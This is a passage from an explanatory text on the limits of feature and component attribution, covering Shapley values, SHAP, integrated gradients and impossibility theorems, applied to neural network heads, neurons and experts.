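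*What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) works out how much of the lost information one can recover by reporting several kinds of score. A semivalue averages a component's effects over sets of the other components, with weights that depend only on the size of the set. Leave-one-out scores, add-one-in scores, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value are all semivalues. Fried proves that, for each component and each group size, all possible semivalues together reveal only the sum of the Harsanyi dividends of the groups of that size that contain the component. These sums determine every coalition value when there are two or three components, but not when there are four or more.

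One of Fried's constructions gives a simple example. Four heads, A, B, C and D, each add 2 on their own. The pairs AB and CD each have a dividend of +1, AC and BD each have −1, and all other joint dividends are zero. Every head belongs to one positive pair and one negative pair, so its pair dividends cancel.

| Active heads | Additive network | Network with pair dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2 | 2 |
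| A and B, or C and D | 4 | 5 |
| A and C, or B and D | 4 | 3 |
| A and D, or B and C | 4 | 4 |
| Any three | 6 | 6 |
| All four | 8 | 8 |

Every semivalue gives every head a score of 2 in both networks. These scores cannot help a researcher find the best circuit of two heads, even though A and B together produce 5 and A and C produce only 3. The second network is not obviously unusual, since adding a head never lowers the behaviour.

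For n components, the semivalues together provide n² − n + 1 independent numbers, but specifying every coalition's value takes 2^n − 1. That is 91 out of 1,023 for ten components, and 651 out of about 67 million for the 26 heads of the John-and-Mary circuit. Fried attributes the lost information to the requirement that a rule treat all components alike. Weighted Shapley values can favour some components over others, and calculating them for enough different weights determines every coalition's value.

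These counts don't show how much a researcher loses in practice, because the scores may capture most of a given game. Fried measured how much they capture in classic applications of the Shapley value, such as dividing airport landing fees among airlines or a bankrupt estate among creditors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results were between 0.90 and 1.00, compared with 0.089 for a random game. Fried concludes that the Shapley value's good record comes from unrepresentative applications. Fried didn't measure neural networks, which could fall anywhere between these extremes.

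### From scores back to behaviour

A more general question is what someone can safely infer about a model from its attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as a hypothesis test. A researcher has a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether slightly raising a loan applicant's income would raise the model's output. The researcher looks only at the attribution scores and answers yes with some probability that may depend on them. Two numbers describe how reliable the answers are:

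- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering yes for any model whose true answer is yes.
- Specificity is the lowest probability of answering no for any model whose true answer is no.

Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes 30 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Whatever percentage the guesser chooses, the two numbers add up to 1. A test is therefore no better than random guessing if

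sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A perfect test would reach 2.

The main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output at the actual input minus the average output over the reference, which can be a distribution of inputs. Linearity extends Shapley's additivity axiom to whole models. If a model is a sum of single-variable functions, SHAP and integrated gradients give each variable its own function's value at the actual input minus that function's average over the reference.

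The theorem also assumes that the inputs vary continuously and that the reference includes values outside the neighbourhood the question is about. In addition, it assumes that the possible models include functions that behave differently near the actual input than farther away. Neural networks meet this second condition, since even a small one can join several straight pieces with different slopes.

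Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a test based on the scores can do no better than random guessing at determining how the model behaves near the input. This affects several common uses of attribution, such as telling a rejected applicant which change would improve the decision, or telling a developer whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore.

The simplest case has one variable, x, whose actual value is 0 and whose reference value is equally likely to be −2 or 2. The three models f = x, f = −x and f = 0 each output 0 at the actual input and average 0 over the reference, so x scores 0 in all three. Suppose the researcher uses this score to decide whether a small increase in x would raise the output. The correct answer is yes for the first model and no for the other two. Because the score is the same in each case, the researcher must answer yes with the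 same probability, h, for all three models. The sensitivity is therefore at most h and the specificity at most 1 − h, so their sum is at most 1.

This can also happen when the score is not 0. The next table gives the values of three functions at five points, and each function is a straight line between neighboring points.

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 0 | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
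| Falling near 0 | −5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Flat near 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The average over the reference is now −5, so the variable's score is 0 − (−5) = 5 for all three functions. We can produce any other score by changing the values at −2 and 2, without changing the behaviour between −1 and 1. With several variables, we sum one such function per variable. Linearity then lets us choose each variable's score and its effect near the input separately. So for any list of scores, there is a model whose true answer is yes and another whose true answer is no.

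Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity, so the theorem does not show that the two are incompatible. Nor does it show that the scores are wrong. When a score is 5, the output is in fact 5 higher at the actual input than on average over the reference. But this difference is not evidence about what happens when the variable changes slightly.

The plain gradient, the slope of the output at the actual input, directly measures the effect of small changes. For the three functions in the table, it is 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues use this contrast to argue that a simpler method can be better than one with more appealing axioms. However, the gradient is reliable only for changes small enough that the slope stays roughly constant. For the function that rises near 0, increasing x from 0 to 2 lowers the output by 5, even though the gradient at 0 is positive.

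### A failure without interactions

A function of one variable has no interactions. The counterexamples with several variables are sums of one-variable functions, so they have no interactions either, and there is no joint effect to divide. The theorem is therefore about a different problem from dividing credit between heads A and B. Everyone agrees on the shares in the counterexamples, but those shares don't determine how the model behaves.

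Giving up completeness would not remove this problem. Leave-one-out scores are not complete in general, but they equal the Shapley values in a model without interactions. With the same reference, they would also give all three functions in the table a score of 5.

The distance to the reference matters more. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference, and the output can rise and fall in between without changing that difference. If the researcher used the single reference value 0.1, the three functions would have scores of −0.1, 0.1 and 0. From these scores and the direction of the change, the researcher could tell whether each function rises, falls or stays flat near the input. But the scores would no longer explain how the output came to be 5 above the average, which may have been the original question.

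### When simplicity makes scores informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem by asking what an explanation rules out. It starts with the functions that a user considers possible. Learning the model's output for one input narrows these to the functions with that output, and getting an explanation narrows them further to those with the same explanation.

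To test whether the explanation adds anything, Günther and colleagues draw a random sample of other inputs and compare the outputs that the remaining functions could produce on it. They call the explanation informative if there is some chance that it excludes at least one pattern of outputs that was possible before. This requirement is weak enough that an explanation restricting the model only in a tiny region around the input meets it, because one of the sampled inputs might fall in that region.

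Even so, SHAP explanations do not meet this standard for decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, by a series of tests, such as whether income is above $40,000, and gives every input in a leaf the same output. The version of SHAP that Günther and colleagues study replaces missing features with typical values, drawn without regard to the features that are present. Its scores depend only on the model's average output and on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. If the features vary continuously, a random sample will almost certainly contain no such inputs. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled input in its own tiny leaf and give it any output without changing the SHAP scores.

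The result also holds for additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, if those functions are trees of unlimited depth. These models are a favorable case for SHAP because they have no interactions, so each score is exactly the feature's own function minus its average. If an income of $50,000 has a SHAP score of 2, the income function is 2 above its average at $50,000, but at $50,001 it could have any value the model allows. As in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, the missing information is about how the function behaves at other inputs, not how to divide credit.

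SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree has a limited depth. A tree of depth at most three has at most eight leaves, so it has at most eight different outputs. Once a sample contains enough inputs with different outputs, the tree must use all its leaves to fit them. This constraint partly determines its SHAP scores, so if the scores are different, the user can rule out that pattern of outputs.

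Gradients follow a similar pattern. They are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and even for functions that stay very close to a straight line, because a tiny wiggle can give such a function any slope at one point without noticeably changing its output anywhere else. If there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change, the gradient at one point restricts the function nearby and is informative. The gradient's advantage in the earlier example is that it always gives the slope at the input, but without such a limit, it does not determine the output at any other point.

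Günther and colleagues prove that, for these complex classes, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative, because changing the model on an arbitrarily small part of the input space is enough to make it fit them all. But an explanation that guarantees something about a whole region can be informative even for a complex model. For instance, if an explanation gives the closest input that receives a different decision, every closer input must receive the same decision as the original. Practical search methods usually can't guarantee that they have found the closest one.

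The standard is also strict in requiring an explanation to exclude a pattern with certainty. A user who considers wildly varying functions unlikely could still learn something from SHAP scores. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work, along with text and language models. They accept that uninformative explanations can be good heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. They are concerned with medical, legal and other high-stakes uses, where people need to draw reliable conclusions.

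### Other conflicts

Earlier theorems identified further properties that attributions cannot always combine.

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved that, for models made of linear pieces, one score per input cannot in general both satisfy a weak form of completeness and stay the same throughout each piece. In one of their examples, the output is 3x1 + x2 whenever both inputs are above 1, so x1 has three times the effect of x2 there. Integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking reverses because the path from the reference (0, 0) first crosses a region where x2 has the larger effect. Srinivas and Fleuret resolve the conflict by also scoring the constant terms inside the network.

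*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, fit a linear model to the network's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input. Its "no free lunch" theorem states that an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another, unless the linear model can reproduce the network exactly. The best explanation therefore depends on which changes to the input matter to the user.

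*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no attribution can both vary smoothly from one person to the next and point everyone who wants a different decision towards a helpful change. The function x² is one such model. To raise the output by a given amount, someone well to the right of 0 needs to move right, and someone well to the left needs to move left. A score that changes smoothly from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would help. Reporting every helpful direction instead of just one may avoid this problem.

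Retraining causes a different problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across training runs and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. Two equally good models can rely on different features, such as income in one and the ratio of debt to income in the other, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them. In their experiments, rankings of such features reversed in up to half of the training runs, and 68 percent of 77 public datasets showed some instability. Averaging the scores over many models makes the ranking stable but produces ties between interchangeable features. The theorem doesn't apply directly to attention heads, because a head in one training run has no fixed counterpart in another.

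### How much do worst cases matter?

The most natural objection is that these theorems depend on models nobody would train. Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over models, so a method that was right for all but one model of each kind would still count as no better than guessing. Training may favour smoother functions than those in the proofs, in which case attribution scores could be much more reliable than the theorems imply.

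This objection has some merit. Günther and colleagues show that assumptions about simplicity can make scores informative, but the person reading the scores needs to know those assumptions. A researcher who relies on a network being smooth therefore needs some evidence of how smooth it is. The scores don't provide this evidence, since a smooth function and a wildly varying one can have identical scores.

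Some of the other conflicts also arise in ordinary models. The conflict that Fokkema and colleagues describe occurs even for x², and they warn that it could occur in most non-trivial models used in practice. One of their examples is an automatic check that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, gradient-based methods gave every pixel a score of zero, although darkening the background would have helped. The reversed rankings that Caraker and colleagues report come from ordinary training runs. These results don't establish how often attributions mislead people in general. An occasional wrong sign might be acceptable when a researcher is choosing which features to test next, but not when a bank is telling a customer how to qualify for a loan.

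The theorems limit what someone can infer from attribution scores alone, for particular questions and classes of models. They don't show that attribution can never help. For example, summing the scores of a complete attribution gives the exact difference in output between the input and the reference.

### From input features to components

Researchers can apply attribution to components by treating one layer's activations as inputs to the rest of the network. These activations vary continuously, later layers can compute complicated functions of them, and common reference values, such as a mean or an activation from another prompt, may be far from the actual values. The assumptions of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem may therefore hold for many activation scores, but the theorem does not establish that they hold for any particular transformer.

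Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a prompt, and changing it to 0 lowers the logit difference by 2. This result doesn't show whether a stronger activation would raise the logit difference further. The effect could peak at an activation of 2.5 and then decline, in which case increasing the activation from 3 to 3.3 would lower the logit difference. Integrated gradients along the same change has the same limitation, because for a single variable it also gives only the difference in output between the endpoints. This limitation matters to researchers who try to steer a model by strengthening or weakening its activations.

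Real components may respond more regularly than this, as most of the units that Ahmad and colleagues studied did. But that regularity broke down outside the signal's normal range, so even for those units, a score measured within the range does not reliably predict the effects of stronger interventions.

The argument about continuous inputs does not directly cover ablation that only switches components on or off. When each component has only two values, a function cannot behave one way close to the input and another way farther off. The scores of an additive network lose no information, so any loss must come from interactions.

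The same reasoning applies to on/off ablation when components can interact. Suppose a researcher knows only that A and B have Shapley values of 4.5 and 3.5, and wants to know whether removing A from the intact network would cause a loss of more than 4. It would in the additive network, where the loss is 4.5, but not in the running example, where it is 3. A test based on the Shapley values must treat the two networks alike, so its sensitivity and specificity again add up to at most 1.

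A limit on the interaction would make the scores informative, much as a limit on depth does for trees. If the researcher knew that the interaction was between −1 and 1, the loss from removing A would be between 4 and 5. Interactions measured in language models are not always that small relative to the scores. In GPT-2 small, head L9H9's interaction with the rest of the network is larger than its equal-split score.

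## What can be reported instead of a single score?

A researcher can run the network once without head A to check whether removing A from the intact network lowers performance by more than 4. In the running example, performance drops by 3, so the answer is no, and the researcher doesn't need A's Shapley value to find this out. Many of the questions people use attribution scores to answer are like this one, and testing them directly often takes less computation.

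### Testing the question directly

Experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* show that testing a specific question directly can take fewer runs of the network than computing attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and asked, for individual features, whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. They found the right answer by running the network at 20 nearby values of the feature. On the tabular datasets, SHAP needed far more runs because it averaged over 500 samples of feature subsets and 100 background examples. Yet SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no attribution method did well on images.

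Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a guarantee for direct tests. Suppose the question is whether increasing a feature by up to δ ever raises the output by at least ε, or never raises it at all. The test tries n random values in that range and answers yes if the output rises at any of them. It never answers yes wrongly, so its specificity is 1. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, the test's sensitivity is

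1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

An output that rises by ε at some point must stay above its starting value within a distance of ε/L on either side. The values within that distance make up a fraction 2ε/(Lδ) of the range, so each random value has that chance of detecting the rise. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the chance is 40 percent, so five runs give a sensitivity of 92 percent.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. With ten features, a random point must fall in the correct 40 percent of all ten ranges, which happens about once in 9,500 tries. Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90 percent, although their formula gives about 22,000. For 20 features, it gives about 210 million. The formula also assumes that the peak is not near the edge of any range. If the peak is at a corner, half of each interval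 is cut off, and ten features require about 22 million runs.

Choosing test points more cleverly can't remove this growth, because Bilodeau and colleagues prove a lower bound for any test that only queries the model. In this example, the bound is about 920 runs for 10 features and 940,000 for 20. Both results also depend on the limit L, which may be hard to establish for a transformer.

Researchers can often answer questions about components without dividing credit among them. If a researcher plans to strengthen a neuron's activation from 3 to 3.3, a few runs between those values will show the effect. Testing the removal of a specified set of attention heads takes one run per prompt, and the result includes all the interactions among them. Searching for the best set is much harder. GPT-2 small, for example, has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 481 million groups of five. Researchers can use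 scores to narrow the search, then test the remaining candidates directly.

### A range over orders

If the question is about shares, a researcher can report the range of shares that different orders produce. For heads A and B, four runs of the network are enough, one for each coalition value. A's share ranges from 3 to 6, and B's from 2 to 5. Which head ranks higher depends on which is restored first.

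With two components, A outranks B in both orders exactly when A's add-one-in score exceeds B's by more than the size of the interaction. In the example, A's lead is 1 and the interaction has size 3, so the ranking depends on the order. If A alone produced 9 and the interaction were still −3, A would get 6 to 9 and would outrank B in either order.

If adding a component changes the value in only one direction, if at all, whatever else is present, then the order in which components are added cannot reverse the sign of its share. In the three-component game where C cancels what A and B produce, adding A changes the value by 6 or 0 and adding C changes it by −6 or 0, so no order can give A a negative share or C a positive one.

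Rankings are less simple with three or more components. If two components' ranges don't overlap, their ranking is the same in every order. But the ranking can also be the same when the ranges do overlap, as in this example:

| | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition value | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A's share ranges from 2 to 6 and B's from −1 to 3. Although these ranges overlap, A's share is larger than B's in all six orders. A gets its lowest share, 2, only in the order C, A, B, where B gets 1. B gets its highest share, 3, only in the order A, B, C, where A gets 4. To rank two components, we therefore have to compare their shares within each order. A ranking that holds in every order also holds for every average over orders, including the Shapley value.

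Finding the full range requires measuring a component's effect in combination with every set of the others, which is impractical for 144 heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead treated everything except one head as a single player, which takes much less computation. Each head then needs four forward passes, but two of them are the same for every head, so GPT-2 small needs 290 passes per pair of prompts. On average, L9H9's credit is positive whether the head comes before or after the rest, while L9H6's changes sign.

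The range from these four runs can be too narrow. In the game where C cancels what A and B produce, A has no effect when it is alone or when both other components are present. The four runs would therefore give A a range of 0 to 0, although A adds 6 when only B is present. Sampling random orders can reveal such cases. A Shapley estimate already requires these runs, so reporting the smallest and largest effects along with the average takes no extra runs, though the true range may still be wider.

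### The interaction as a finding

Epidemiologists often report an interaction as a result in its own right. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use data on the risk of lung cancer:

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

The interaction is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = 2.99 percentage points. If these differences are causal, preventing asbestos exposure would avoid 3.55 cases per 100 smokers but only 0.56 per 100 non-smokers, so a programme with limited funds should start with smokers. On a ratio scale, the interaction is negative and would favour starting with non-smokers, because asbestos multiplies their risk by 6.1 but smokers' risk by only 4.7. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on the scale, and the relevant scale depends on the decision being made.

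VanderWeele and Knol recommend giving the risks for all four groups, or at least comparing every group with the same reference group. A reader who sees only the ratios 6.1 and 4.7 can't tell which group has the highest risk or whether the interaction in percentage points is positive. The equivalent for heads A and B is to report all four values (0, 6, 5 and 8) so that readers can calculate any score they prefer.

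Some interactions don't depend on the scale. In a breast cancer trial that VanderWeele and Knol describe, a treatment with tamoxifen did better than one without it for most patients, but worse for those under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels. Such a reversal remains on any scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order. The reversal of L9H6's effect between noising and denoising is similar, at least for a single pair of prompts.

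A researcher can also report how much of one component's effect depends on another. In the near-AND network from the previous section, A's effect is 8 with B present and 1 without it, so seven-eighths of A's effect depends on B. B's effect is 7 with A present and 0 without it, so all of it depends on A. These fractions don't have to add up to 1, because each describes a different experiment.

#### What the sign can tell

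A positive interaction suggests that some outcomes require both causes, but it proves this only under certain conditions. Suppose the outcome is either 0 or 1 for each person. VanderWeele and Knol explain that a positive interaction is sufficient proof if neither cause ever prevents the outcome in anyone. Without that assumption, they use a stricter test:

risk with both − risk with the first only − risk with the second only > 0.

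For any one person, this difference equals 1 if the outcome occurs with both causes but with neither one alone, and it is 0 or negative otherwise. A positive average therefore proves that such people exist and gives a lower bound on how common they are. For smoking and asbestos, the average is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 = 2.88 percent, again assuming the differences are causal. Such people may still exist if the average is zero or negative.

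Epidemiologists need this argument because they can't observe the same person under all four conditions. A network researcher can run the same prompt with both heads, each head alone, and neither head, then count the prompts on which the model needs both heads to answer correctly.

The sign is also more informative alongside the individual effects. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, compare two ways in which an exposure can cause disease through damage. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and in their simplified account the inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues, so the whole effect is an interaction. High radiation exposure damages the gonads, and that damage causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so there is no interaction. They argue that researchers should treat such interactions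 as information about the process instead of a statistical nuisance.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of activation patching. In the John-and-Mary circuit, they distinguish three patterns:

| Effect when restored in the corrupted run | Interaction with the rest of the model | Main examples | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Name movers and the backups that resemble them | The head adds less when the rest of the model has the clean prompt |
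| Near zero | Positive | Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | The head helps only when other heads are active |
| Negative | Positive | Negative name movers | The head does harm, but less of it in the clean run |

A positive interaction alone isn't enough to distinguish the second pattern from the third, and a negative one doesn't prove that a head backs up any particular other head.

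Researchers have to change components together to find out which ones interact. The 26 heads in this circuit form 325 pairs, but grouping the heads by their seven known roles leaves only 21 pairs of groups. For most behaviours, nobody knows the roles in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest automating the search for components with similar functions, which would make interactions easier to measure.

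### One score under a stated convention

Sometimes a single number per component is the most practical choice, for example when an engineer has to sort hundreds of components. Il Idrissi and colleagues propose constructing one by choosing a quantity of interest, then a value function that equals this quantity when everything is present, and then a sharing rule. If researchers report all three choices, readers can tell what the score means.

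| Choice | A possible statement for heads A and B | The Mixtral study by Dixit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | Logit difference on the clean prompt, relative to the corrupted one | Performance on arithmetic, language identification and naming capitals |
| Value function | Heads outside the set take their activations from the corrupted prompt | Experts outside the set contribute nothing |
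| Sharing rule | Equal weight for both orders | Average over 1,000 random orders, as an estimate of the Shapley value |

Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the value function the most important choice. In one of their examples, the model is x1 + x2 + x1·x2 and its two inputs are correlated. For a correlation of 0.5 and the input (2, 0), the Shapley values are 3.25 and −1.75 if the value function averages the model's output given the known inputs. With the same sharing rule but a value function designed to account for the correlation, they are 2 and 0.

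A modest argument for using the Shapley value as a default is that it gives all orders equal weight. This is the maximum-entropy choice, so it builds in no preference for any order.

#### Shapley values for neural units

Dixit and colleagues estimated Shapley values for neurons in small networks that classify digits, the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, and 1,987 filters in a network that generates faces. For Mixtral, they used nine tasks, such as adding seven-digit numbers and identifying the language of a sentence. This took almost nine days on one A100 processor, even with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits.

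One use of the scores was to compare tasks. In Mixtral's first six layers, the experts' scores were highly correlated across all nine tasks. In later layers, they were similar for tasks within a domain, such as arithmetic, but differed sharply between domains. This suggests that the early experts are general-purpose and the later ones more specialised.

The researchers also used the scores to choose which neurons to remove from digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons. Removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with penalties on large weights, but only to 50 percent in networks trained without them. Removing the other 160 instead did no harm in the penalised networks and slightly reduced accuracy in the rest. The penalties had apparently made the networks rely on fewer neurons.

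Because the face generator outputs an image, the researchers gave each filter a separate Shapley value for every pixel of 32 generated faces, then grouped filters with similar contributions. Removing a group associated with brown hair made the person blond, and removing one associated with teeth produced a closed-lip smile. But when they removed the groups for both eyes and teeth, a dark shape appeared around the eyes. The researchers could use the scores to find promising edits, but they had to remove the filters to learn what those edits would do.

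Redundancy also showed up only when the researchers removed experts. One expert in Mixtral's first layer scored highly on every task, and removing it lowered average accuracy, which had been 87.8 percent, by 16 percent. Removing the other seven experts in that layer together caused no significant drop. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual scores can't show whether two units depend on each other or do the same job. They leave the analysis of the 32,640 possible pairs among 256 experts to future work.
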